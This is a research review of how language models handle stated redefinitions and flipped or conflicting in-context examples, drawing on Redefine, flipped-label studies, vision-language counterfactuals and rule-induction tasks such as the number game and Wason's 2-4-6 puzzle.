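Models could also refuse to answer. Among the Llama models' completely wrong free answers (those that were neither correct nor anchored), refusals made up an average of 56% for the 8B model, 39% for the 70B and 1% for the 405B. Stringli and colleagues take the decline as a sign of false confidence in larger models. In the Mistral family, however, the share rose from 7% for the smallest model to 16–18% for the two larger ones. Demonstrations nearly eliminated refusals in the Llama models, presumably because they showed that the redefinition was a legitimate exercise.

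Multiple choice usually produced more anchoring on the hardest questions, as the table shows for Llama 70B and 405B, perhaps because having the usual answer among the options made models more likely to choose it. Swaps also produced more anchoring than plain new values. Redefined units produced less anchoring than redefined constants, though larger models again anchored more. An easy unit question defines a minute as 100 seconds and asks how many seconds are in two minutes.

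On the hardest swap questions, half of the models anchored least when the prompt included demonstrations. A model's best and worst results differed by an average of 16 points depending on whether it was given no demonstrations, a few demonstrations or step-by-step prompting. Step-by-step prompting didn't prevent anchoring, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking mode reduced it only slightly.

### Does longer reasoning help or hurt?

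Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) included Redefine in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, a search for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 for reasoning traces of different lengths, and used the built-in low, medium and high reasoning settings for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

On Redefine, o3 and o4-mini performed about the same as their reasoning traces grew longer, and Claude Sonnet 4 improved. Performance on most of the other contest tasks also held steady or improved, although Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on Memo Trap with extended reasoning than without it.

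Gema and colleagues did find tasks on which longer reasoning hurts. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds several irrelevant probability puzzles and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. Gema and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning exposes different weaknesses from those that appeared with larger models. On the redefinition tasks, these three models showed no sign of reverting to the usual meaning as they reasoned for longer.

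### Redefine in late 2026

The most recent results on Redefine come from Wu and Xiao, who used all 1,244 items in a November 2026 study to check that models could follow a stated definition. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra followed the definition on 99.8% of the items, and its GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, did so on only 63.0%.

When Wu and Xiao removed the redefinition and asked the questions again, both OpenAI models used the usual meaning on about 98% of the items. So the models still have the prior, and the redefinition overrides it almost every time. The result also makes memorisation a less serious worry. The items have been public for years and could well be in the models' training data, but a model that had memorised the answer key would tend to give the redefined answer even without the redefinition.

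The DeepSeek result shows that the problem hasn't disappeared from current models. Its score is close to that of the 8-billion-parameter PaLM model in 2022, although the two studies may have scored answers differently. The cause is less clear, because Wu and Xiao report the test without the redefinition only for the OpenAI models, and 63% on a two-option task could reflect a strong prior on some items, guessing on others, or both.

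Even a score of 99.8% on Redefine has limited meaning, because each item mainly requires a model to notice the new value and use it once. The items resemble the comprehension checks of Wu and colleagues, which GPT-4 usually passed before failing at the longer task. The reversed sum-free question is more demanding because a model has to keep using the unusual definition throughout a proof, including at the step where the well-known proof does something else. GPT-6-astra may well be able to do this, but its Redefine score isn't evidence that it can.

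### When the definition is missing

Wu and Xiao mainly studied what happens when the prompt doesn't include the definition. They invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. Some terms were common words with a new meaning, some were invented words, and some were ordinary words used in the usual way. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers when models did not see the definitions.

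| Kind of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2 | 36.5 |
| Invented word | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ordinary word, usual meaning | 14.8 | 4.2 |

The models made more errors on common words with new meanings than on invented words. An invented word is recognizably unfamiliar, and the model has no usual meaning to substitute for the prompt's definition.

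These errors were also hard to detect. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong on the first attempt, and on 93 of those it repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. When common words were given new meanings, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones.

Supplying the definition from the source raised the model's accuracy from 70% to 97%. When the model wrote its own definition from general knowledge, accuracy reached only 71%, because the definitions it wrote corrected 86 answers but made 79 others wrong. Some questions shared wording with the source definitions, which made them easier to answer by matching words. The source definition still raised accuracy from 62% to 91% on the 180 questions that Wu and Xiao's check for this overlap did not flag.

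These errors don't count as override, because the prompt contains no definition for the model to override. GPT-6-astra got more than a third of the questions about redefined common words wrong when the prompt left out the definitions, but almost none of the Redefine items wrong when the prompt included them. The remedies also differ, because finding a missing definition doesn't help a model that already has the definition and overrides it.

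GPT-5.6-terra answered 1,500 questions about terms in real contracts, first without the definitions and then with them. With the definitions, it corrected 163 of its 320 errors but got 83 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. In the 157 errors that remained, the term's usual meaning may have overridden the definition in the prompt. A model that sorted these errors attributed 53 to this cause.

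Wu and Xiao don't treat those labels as established causes, and caution is warranted because some definitions refer to other parts of the contract that the model couldn't see, and some questions were faulty. One of the researchers reviewed nine contract questions, chosen largely because other models had disagreed about them, and judged six invalid or insufficiently supported by the source.

### New definitions of the same concept

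A test can also define a mathematical concept in a new way without changing the concept itself. TaoBench (2026) does this with theorem provers, models that write proofs for a computer to check. The provers are less accurate when a problem defines the same concepts differently from the standard library, the shared collection of definitions and results that such proofs normally use.

This is related to override but isn't a case of it. If two definitions describe the same concept, a theorem that is true under one is true under the other, so the prior answer and the prompt answer are the same. However, the new definition can change how the theorem has to be proved. A prover may fail because it tries steps that suit only the library's definition, or because it can no longer use results the library had already proved. Only the first of these causes has much to do with a prior. The computer check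 does reject proofs that silently assume the wrong definition.

### Examples that don't carry the definition

Nearly all of these tests state the new meaning outright. Some also include demonstrations, but these have a different function from {2, 4, 5} in the sum-free question. The fixed demonstration that Wei and colleagues used for Redefine contains an instruction to view a number as text, without computing anything, and gives 9 as the first digit of 998+109. (A model that did the addition would get 1,107 and answer 1.) When this demonstration comes before a question about π, it shows that the task is to follow odd instructions but gives no information about the value of π.

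The worked additions in base 9 come closer to testing whether a model can learn from an example that it misread a definition, because each one shows the rule in use. But the prompt already names the base, so a model that follows the instruction doesn't need the additions. Neither test requires the model to use an example to correct its first reading.

A version of Redefine could test whether a model can infer a new definition by leaving out the new value, stating that π × 2 = 924, and asking for the first digit of π. The model would have to detect that the usual value doesn't fit and work out that π is 462. A model that scores 99.8% when the prompt states the value might do much worse on this version, or just as well. Studies that flip the labels on demonstrations come closer to testing this, because the examples can be the only evidence of the new rule.

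## Tests whose examples contradict what the model expects

In a flipped-label test, the experimenter takes a task such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative and swaps the labels on the examples without saying so. Only the examples show that the familiar words have unusual meanings. Small models have mostly kept to the ordinary labels. Some large models from 2022 and 2023 followed the swapped labels on most items, though less reliably than they followed the ordinary ones.

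### How a flipped-label test works

A small version of the prompt might contain three labeled reviews and a new one.

| Review | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|
| A joy from start to finish. | negative |
| I wanted my money back. | positive |
| Dull, loud and far too long. | positive |
| The best film I've seen this year. | ? |

The prior answer for the last review is "positive", but the prompt answer is "negative" because all three demonstrations have the opposite of their usual label. Each one is a discriminating example, but the prompt never states the rule. A reader might suspect that the reviews were mislabeled by mistake, which is plausible with three examples and much less so with thirty.

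Many of these studies score answers against the ordinary labels, so a low score means the model followed the examples. On a task with two labels, a model that ignores the examples keeps its usual accuracy, and one that guesses gets about 50%. A model that is normally right 80% of the time gets 20% if it swaps every answer.

In several papers, a model "overrides" its prior when it follows the flipped labels. In this report so far, "override" has meant the opposite, that the model gives the prior answer despite the prompt.

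### The early dispute over whether labels matter

The first large study suggested that the labels on a prompt's examples hardly mattered. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. They used each model with two methods of choosing an answer and counted the results as 12 models. They tested the models on 26 datasets, but ran the two largest on only six of them. With 16 examples in the prompt, replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points.

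Other features of the demonstrations mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with unrelated sentences, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups they tested. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label directly. The demonstrations seemed to help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were allowed.

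But random labels don't really contradict the ordinary meaning. On a two-label task about half of them are still correct, and the rest follow no rule that a model could learn, so it is sensible to rely on the ordinary meaning. A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to a flipped-label test, because every label was wrong. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification tasks but still did significantly better than with no demonstrations. Since the scoring used the ordinary labels, GPT-J was evidently still using meanings that none of the examples supported.

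A year later, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped from none to all of the labels in the prompt's examples on six two-label tasks. Each prompt had 32 examples, 16 for each label. Scored against the ordinary labels, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 got 90.3% with no labels flipped and 22.5% with all of them flipped. If all its answers were one of the two labels, it followed the flipped examples on 77.5% of the items. The lowest score for Google's PaLM models was 31%. The GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, and small models' scores generally changed little.

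A model might also fail this test because it can't learn any rule from examples. Jerry Wei and colleagues therefore tried labels unrelated to the task, such as "foo" and "bar". Models almost always did better with these than with flipped labels, and medium-sized models did much better. Both versions require a model to learn which label goes with which kind of input, but only the flipped version requires it to set aside the labels' usual meaning. The difference is good evidence that the model's prior expectations about the labels caused some of its errors on the flipped version.

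In the same comparison, Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, learned "foo" and "bar" better than PaLM did, by 9.6 points at the smallest size, but it never scored below chance with flipped labels. The training that made it better at learning from examples also seems to have made it rely more on the labels' ordinary meanings. Nearly all models in use today have had a much more elaborate form of this training, so the result may not apply to them.

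Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disagreed with both of the earlier papers. They tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, with every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that would fit in the prompt. They recorded the probability of each label as well as the model's answer, which made the effect of random labels much easier to see. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on film reviews, random labels lowered the average log probability of the correct label by 0.51. With natural logarithms, that is a drop of about 40% in the label's typical probability.

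Kossen and colleagues suggest four reasons why Min and colleagues found so little effect: they looked only at the models' answers, stopped at 16 demonstrations, used mostly small models, and may have included tasks on which the models were close to guessing anyway. Another experiment showed that models can learn a rule they can't have met in training. It used private messages between two of the researchers, and almost all the models learned from labeled examples to tell the writers apart better than chance.

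With flipped labels, the models in this study learned to give the flipped answer more often than chance, but they stayed less certain than with ordinary labels. The study measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one label and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. For the largest Llama 2 model, flipping the labels raised entropy by 0.17 on film reviews (maximum about 0.69) and by 1.00 on a news task with four labels (maximum about 1.39). The curves had flattened by the time the prompt was full, so more examples would probably not have closed the gap.

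Kossen and colleagues present this as evidence against the claim that large models can set a prior aside. But the two findings are compatible, since a model can follow the flipped labels on most items and still be less sure of them. Lower certainty doesn't mean the prior has overridden the prompt, as long as the model gives the answer that follows from the prompt. It may not even be a mistake, because a careful person who saw cheerful reviews marked "negative" would also keep some doubt about the labels. The plateau is harder to justify this way, since that doubt should shrink as the examples accumulate.

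When a prompt contained equal numbers of ordinary and flipped examples, models also tended to follow whichever kind came last. A counterexample just before the question may therefore have more effect than the same counterexample at the top of a long prompt.

### A rate that can only be zero

Krishna Kumar (2025) later tested whether small open models can follow flipped labels at all. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* covers eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, with up to eight demonstrations. Krishna Kumar's answer to whether a few examples can change what labels mean to such models is "decisively no", based mainly on a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition.

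This rate counts an answer only if it matches both the item's true label and the label that the flipped demonstrations support. Flipping always changes the label, so no answer can match both. This is also true of the tasks with three or four labels, where the flip moves each label to the next one in a cycle. A model would score zero whether it followed the flipped labels perfectly, ignored them or guessed at random, so the zero is no evidence about the models.

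The abstract describes the rate differently, as correctness under the flipped meanings. That measure would be informative, and Krishna Kumar reports it under the name "prompt alignment". With eight flipped demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the flipped label on 52.6% of the film reviews in SST-2 and 51.6% of those in IMDB. Krishna Kumar interprets this as incoherent output that satisfies neither the true labels nor the flipped ones. That can't happen on a two-label task, because the analysis leaves out answers that match no label, and each remaining answer matches exactly one of the two. On SST-2, the 52.6% and the model's accuracy of 47.4% add up to 100%.

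Guessing would also give about half. The model may have guessed, given the same label almost every time, or followed the examples on some reviews and the labels' usual meanings on others. But the examples clearly had an effect, because without them the same model gave the usual label on 90.4% of the reviews.

We can calculate how often each of the eight models gave the flipped label on SST-2 from the accuracies in the paper's appendix. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the share of opposite labels when all eight demonstrations were correct, so those answers were simply errors.

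| Model | 1 flipped example | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped | 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 21.5% | 16.6% | 33.6% | 62.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 13.4% | 23.6% | 31.4% | 52.6% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 23.9% | 28.3% | 32.0% | 44.2% | 9.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 12.7% | 13.0% | 19.3% | 39.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.7% | 21.7% | 35.3% | 47.9% | 6.0% |
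| Gemma 3 1B | 16.0% | 20.8% | 26.5% | 33.1% | 15.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.0% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 15.0% | 27.0% | 37.0% | 6.9% |

Every model gave the flipped label more often with eight flipped examples than with one, and most showed no sign of levelling off at eight. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B followed the examples on well over half of the reviews. Its instruction-tuned version did so 10 percentage points less often, and Flan-PaLM differed from PaLM in the same direction. Gemma 3 4B kept to the ordinary label on more than 80% of the reviews despite eight flipped examples. These results show that small models have strong priors, but not that examples can't overcome them. Eight examples is also a fairly weak test, given that Jerry Wei and colleagues used 32.

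A month earlier, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested seven models of about a billion parameters on prompts with up to 32 demonstrations, flipping the labels consistently and counting the flipped labels as correct. All seven models did better with demonstrations than without. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model without demonstrations will use the ordinary labels. If the baseline was also scored against the flipped labels, it starts very low, and even random guessing would improve on it.

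### When the instruction and the examples disagree

Krishna Kumar's prompts also begin by telling the model that it is a sentiment classifier and asking it to label the review POS or NEG. This instruction stays the same when the labels in the examples are flipped, so it calls for labeling a cheerful review POS while the examples call for NEG. Since the prompt supports both answers, it is debatable whether giving the ordinary label counts as overriding it. Jerry Wei and colleagues mainly used a bare list of inputs and outputs, with no instruction to compete with the examples. This difference may partly explain why the later models seem more likely to keep the ordinary labels.

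Kossen and colleagues told models that the labels in the examples were flipped. This helped when the prompt had few examples but made no difference once it had many. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) used a harder task, deciding whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, and swapped "yes" and "no" in the answers. Gemma 2 27B performed very poorly when it was given only examples.

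Bornschein and colleagues found that an instruction beginning "All answers are flipped!" improved accuracy considerably. But they tested it only on models they had fine-tuned on the flipped task, so the result doesn't show how much the instruction would help a model without that training. To separate the effect of the instruction from that of the examples, an experimenter could keep the flipped examples fixed and compare three instructions: one that asks for the ordinary labels, a neutral one, and one that announces the flip.

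### Pictures that contradict expectations

More recent evidence that examples can counteract a prior comes from models that read images. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) altered pictures to contradict what a model would expect. One shows a peacock with three legs, and another shows a diamond-shaped stop sign. When asked how many of the peacock's legs are visible, models often answer two.

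The benchmark has 510 pictures that conflict with an expectation and 650 ordinary ones. Each demonstration is another picture, such as one of a dog with five legs, paired with the correct answer. The researchers mixed both kinds of picture and, where possible, balanced the answers so that a model couldn't gain by favoring a common one. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when two sizes of the Qwen3-VL model were given 16 demonstrations instead of none.

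| Task | 8B, conflicting | 8B, ordinary | 235B, conflicting | 235B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting an animal's legs | +8.6 | 0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Color of an animal | +6.7 | +3.3 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape of a traffic sign | +4.8 | +7.5 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction an object faces | −11.5 | +0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Position of one object relative to another | −3.4 | +7.8 | +12.3 | +2.9 |

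Across all five tasks, the 235-billion-parameter model gained 27.2 points on the conflicting pictures and 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 15.1 points on the conflicting pictures and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that if the examples had only taught the answer format, the gains should have been about equal for both kinds of picture.

Part of the contrast arises because the largest model was already close to the maximum on ordinary pictures and had little room to improve there. The counting results are more informative, because accuracy fell slightly on ordinary animals and rose a lot on altered ones. We would expect this if the examples led the model to count legs instead of recalling the usual number. Recalling how many legs a peacock has always gives the right answer for an ordinary peacock, but a model that counts them will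 sometimes miscount.

The gains were smaller and less selective in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. On two of the tasks, the demonstrations made the 8-billion-parameter model worse at the conflicting pictures. Small models also performed about the same when the researchers shuffled the demonstrations' answers, so they were probably making little use of those answers. This agrees with the flipped-label results for small models more closely than the faulty zero in "Semantic Anchors" would suggest. Models of roughly 30 billion parameters from five families all improved, by between 9.7 and 30.3 points on conflicting and ordinary pictures combined, so the benefit for larger models wasn't limited to Qwen3-VL.

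In a separate test, Qwen3-VL had to count between 8 and 16 plain shapes, for which it has no particular expectation. Examples helped with some numbers and hurt with others, so they didn't supply a skill the model lacked. Examples are therefore useful for telling whether a model's expectations caused an error or the model can't do the task. If a few examples remove the error, the model could probably do the task all along. An error that remains may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that it failed to learn from the examples.

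These demonstrations require less of a model than a flipped label does, because every word keeps its usual meaning. They show that the question really is about what is in the picture, whereas {2, 4, 5} in the original sum-free question corrects how the reader applies the definition. Success with the peacock is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the same model would learn from {2, 4, 5}.

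### Worked solutions that no longer help

Strong models often do as well on mathematics problems without examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts that included worked solutions to other problems. For example, if a grove has 15 trees, and 21 after workers plant more, the workers planted 21 − 15 = 6. The models were tested on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of 5,000 high-school competition problems. For models such as Qwen2.5 72B, adding worked solutions rarely gave better results than just asking for step-by-step reasoning.

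Some of the apparent benefit of examples on GSM8K came from the scoring. The prompt asked for the answer in a box, but widely used evaluation programs took the last number in a model's output as its answer, so they marked some correct answers wrong. Examples that ended with "So the answer is" led models to write answers in a form the programs could read. When Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, prompts without examples did best.

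They also deliberately damaged the worked solutions. Replacing half of the text with "XXX", or shuffling all the words, made little difference to the Qwen2.5 models in most settings. Better solutions, written by stronger models such as DeepSeek R1, were not reliably better than none. Examples did help some weaker or older models, including Llama 2 7B, perhaps because those models couldn't produce the intermediate steps on their own.

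Cheng and colleagues may slightly overstate their conclusion that strong models tend to ignore the examples. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but it got only 91 problems wrong both times. The examples evidently changed its answers to many problems without making it more accurate overall.

Ignoring these examples does no harm because they are redundant. The answer to a new problem is the same with or without the story about the trees, and a strong model can already subtract. The labels on ordinary film reviews are also redundant for a model that already uses "positive" correctly, which helps explain why randomizing them reduced performance so little in 2022.

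Unlike a redundant example, a discriminating example can change the answer. In the Maastricht competition problem, a model that skips the example {1, 2} may count 37 sum-free subsets instead of 24. The worked solutions in Cheng and colleagues' study never change what a problem means, so the results don't show whether strong models also skip examples that do. Training on many prompts with redundant examples might teach models to skim examples. But a strong model might equally well notice when an example conflicts with its reading and go back to the definition.

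### One odd example among many

The sum-free question has only one discriminating example, so it also matters how models treat a single example that differs from the rest. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested this with arithmetic problems in which the model has to infer a hidden operation. For example, a prompt might contain 3 ? 4 = 7, 5 ? 2 = 7 and 6 ? 3 = 18. The first two equations fit addition, which gives 9 for 4 ? 5, while only the third fits multiplication, which gives 20.

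The models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. In a second task, they had to learn the meanings of invented words, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat". Jiao and colleagues corrupted one example at a time, so a clear majority stayed correct. Across the two tasks, this lowered accuracy by 16 points on average, and by as much as 58 points in the arithmetic task. Accuracy fell even when seven of the eight examples were correct. The size of the drop also depended on where the corrupted example appeared in the prompt.

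When the corrupted example turned a right answer in the arithmetic task into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed that example's rule 81% of the time for Qwen3 4B and 71% of the time for Llama 3.2 3B.

Without examples, the models could only guess, so they had no useful prior answer. The conflict here is between examples, so the errors aren't override. But the result counts against one simple explanation of override, that models overlook any outnumbered example, because these small models gave the odd example too much weight.

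In the sum-free question, by contrast, the example that stands out should be given that weight. It contradicts none of the others, which fit both readings of the definition. An equivalent arithmetic prompt would contain 2 ? 2 = 4, 0 ? 0 = 0 and 3 ? 4 = 12. Addition and multiplication both fit the first two equations, but only multiplication fits all three, so the third shows which operation is meant, however many uninformative examples surround it. A model that dismissed 3 ? 4 = 12 as a mistake would get the next problem wrong, even though dismissing 6 ? 3 = 18 in the earlier prompt would lead to the right answer. To handle both prompts, a model has to check whether one rule fits every example before it discounts any of them.

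## Tests in which models work with number rules and sets

Psychologists have long used number puzzles to study how people find a rule that fits a few examples, and researchers have recently given the same puzzles to language models. The puzzles include no stated definition that competes with the examples, which makes it easier to see how a model uses them. Other tests check whether models can handle small sets reliably, or apply a rule they can't have seen before. Almost all the results come from models released in 2025 or earlier and may well understate what models can do in late 2026.

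### The number game

In the number game, a hidden computer program produces certain numbers from 1 to 100. The player sees a few of them, such as 2, 4 and 6, and judges which others the program is likely to produce. The game has no official right answer. A player who thinks the program produces even numbers will accept 88, and one who thinks it produces small numbers will accept 5. Joshua Tenenbaum introduced the game in the 1990s. Teachers often use it to explain how psychologists model learning, according to *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026).

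In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) compared people with OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model. They used 255 sets of one to four examples from an existing study, in which at least nine people had judged each number. For each set, they asked o1-mini about every number from 1 to 100 and repeated this ten times.

People and o1-mini differed most when they saw a single example. People who saw only 15 tended to accept some nearby numbers and some other multiples of 5, while o1-mini accepted little apart from 15 itself. When it saw both 15 and 70, it found a rule that fit them, as people did. When the two examples were close together, such as 3 and 10, people favored numbers near the examples and became gradually less willing to accept numbers farther away, but o1-mini showed no such gradient. It relied more on mathematical rules than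 people did and needed more examples before it would generalize.

Bazigaran and Sohn also tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3 8B, whose answers were less systematic. DeepSeek V3 rarely went beyond the examples, while Llama 3 8B sometimes accepted nearly every number.

The one result for newer models comes from *CogGym* (2026), a collection of psychology experiments for comparing people and models. In one case, the examples are 15, 39 and 35, and the question is whether 41 is likely to come next. Two of the 11 people who answered (18%) said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each said yes in all ten runs, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd. Their answers look like the same preference for rules, but the researchers picked this case because the models disagreed so sharply with people, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

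### What a fit with no prior means

To find out why o1-mini differed from people, Bazigaran and Sohn compared both with a Bayesian model of an ideal player. The model has a list of possible concepts, including rules (such as primes or multiples of 5) and intervals (such as 20 to 30, or just the number 7). Each concept has a prior probability, which is how plausible it is before any examples appear. The model also favors narrow concepts, because it treats each example as a random draw from the concept. If a concept h contains |h| numbers, the probability of n particular examples is 1/|h|ⁿ. To judge a new number, the model adds up the probabilities of all the concepts that contain it.

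The researchers then removed or changed parts of this model and measured how far its predictions were from the actual answers. In the table, 0 means a perfect match and 1 means the worst possible match.

| Version of the Bayesian model | Distance from people | Distance from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and intervals weighted equally | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Weights chosen to fit the answers | 0.30 | 0.49 |
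| Ignores how narrow a concept is | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the most probable concept | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Has no prior and uses only the concept that best fits the examples | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The version with no prior described people worst and o1-mini best. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that models answer mainly from expectations formed in training. If those expectations alone determined its answers, we might expect o1-mini to settle on a familiar concept, such as multiples of 5, after seeing only the number 15.

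These likelihoods probably explain the better fit. After the single example 15, the concept "15 and nothing else" has a likelihood of 1, while "multiples of 5", which has 20 members, has a likelihood of 1/20. Without a prior that makes one-number concepts implausible, the first concept scores higher, and the player accepts only 15. After 15 and 70, "multiples of 5" has a likelihood of 1/400, compared with 1/3,136 for the interval from 15 to 70, so a rule can score higher than an interval. Both results match what o1-mini did.

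This explanation is less convincing for {2, 4, 6}. A player with no prior would favor the interval from 2 to 6 over the even numbers, and so would accept 3 and reject 8. That fits poorly with a model that relies on rules. When the researchers kept the prior and adjusted it to fit o1-mini, the best setting put all the weight on rules and none on intervals, which is itself a kind of strong prior. A distance of 0.42 is also a looser fit than the 0.30 for people.

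"No prior" here means only that a particular set of starting probabilities didn't help predict the answers. o1-mini's reluctance to go beyond a single example could still be a habit from training. The game also has no standard meaning that conflicts with a stated one, so the model had nothing to override. The result does suggest that a model can rely too heavily on the examples in its prompt, as the small models did when they followed one corrupted arithmetic example.

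Another limitation of the number game is that every example is positive. If 7 appeared after 2, 4 and 6, it would show that "even numbers" is too narrow a guess, but no positive example can show that a guess is too broad, for instance because it wrongly includes 8. Similarly, in the original sum-free question, only the set that fails, {2, 4, 5}, can show that the looser reading is wrong.

### The 2-4-6 task

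Players of an older puzzle can discover such failures for themselves. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. To find the rule, they could propose other triples and learn whether each one fitted. Suppose a player guesses that the numbers go up by two and proposes 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24. Both triples fit, but the rule was only that the numbers increase. Proposing 1, 2, 3, which breaks the guess but fits the rule, would have exposed the error. Only six people got the rule right on their first attempt, though 21 did eventually.

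*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on a version of this task. Three were run both with and without reasoning traces, making 11 setups, and each setup played 80 games. In each game, the model was given one triple that fitted the hidden rule and at least three other plausible rules. It then alternated for 45 rounds between guessing the rule and testing a new triple. It was told the result of each test but not whether its guesses were right.

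The researchers measured confirmation bias with a ratio that Wason had used, the number of incompatible tests divided by the number of compatible ones. A test is compatible if the proposed triple fits the model's current guess, and incompatible if it doesn't. A ratio of 0.25 means one incompatible test for every four compatible ones, and a lower ratio means more confirmation bias. In one example, the starting triple was 12, −36, −36 and the hidden rule was that all the numbers are even. The model guessed that the second and third numbers had to be equal, tested 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, was told that both fit the hidden rule, and kept its guess.

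Two remedies came from research on people. In "Think in Opposites", the model is told to pick a feature of the example, imagine a triple with the opposite feature, and test that triple. In "Dual Goal", it is told to find two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for triples called MED, where MED means every triple that isn't DAX. The table gives the percentage of games in which a model named the right rule at some point.

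| Model | Ratio, plain prompt | Success, plain prompt | Think in Opposites | Dual Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without reasoning traces* | | | | |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.72 | 23 | 29 | 13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.50 | 33 | 36 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.37 | 21 | 38 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 11 | 16 | 14 |
| *With reasoning traces* | | | | |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.15 | 21 | 36 | 40 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.19 | 34 | 48 | 58 |
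| Qwen3 32B | 0.14 | 41 | 61 | 60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.32 | 35 | 46 | 50 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.36 | 50 | 59 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 73 | 78 | 78 |

In the six setups with reasoning traces, the remedies raised average success from 42% to 56%, which is the paper's headline result. In the other five, Think in Opposites raised the average from 19% to 25%, and Dual Goal lowered it to 13%.

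In both groups, setups with higher ratios tended to find more rules. But the ratio can't fully explain the differences in success, because switching on reasoning made all three Qwen3 models more successful while making them test fewer incompatible triples. The scoring may also contribute to the link, since one correct guess in any round counts as success. A model that changes its guess often has more chances to succeed, even if it then moves on to a wrong rule.

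The researchers wondered whether models succeeded only when the hidden rules matched the rules they expected. In a further test, they gave the three Qwen3 models a list of candidate rules and told them that each was equally likely. Success with the plain prompt rose to between 69% and 79%, even with only five guesses, and higher ratios still went with more success. Jhaveri and colleagues describe this as holding the prior constant. That is true only if the models believed the rules were equally likely, and we can't assume they did when the question is whether prompts override priors. The rise in success also suggests that models often failed in the main test because they never thought of the right rule, since this time it was on the list.

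Training could produce some of the same benefit. Qwen3 8B's success rate rose from 21% to 59% after the researchers fine-tuned it on tests that Qwen3 32B had chosen under Think in Opposites. Another version of the 8B model, fine-tuned on tests that the 8B model itself had chosen in the same way, also got better at correcting its mistakes in mathematics. With up to five more attempts after a wrong answer, it solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 contest, compared with 33% for the original model.

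### Failing to look for a counterexample and ignoring one

A model that tests only 2, 4, 4 and 4, 6, 6 hasn't ignored any evidence, since all the feedback it has received is consistent with its guess. Its mistake is not testing triples that could disprove the guess. The sum-free question already supplies a counterexample, {2, 4, 5}, and the reader only has to notice that the label doesn't fit. A model could be poor at looking for counterexamples and good at noticing them, or the reverse, so the low ratios in *Failing to Falsify* aren't evidence that models ignore counterexamples in prompts.

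The ratio doesn't measure how many counterexamples a player finds. If the guess is "the second and third numbers are equal", then 2, 4, 6 is an incompatible test, which refutes the guess only if the answer is yes. A compatible test can also refute a guess if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess. A player who guesses "all odd" when the rule is "all prime" gets a no for 9, 15, 21 and learns that the guess is wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this point, which goes back to a 1987 critique of Wason, and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad.

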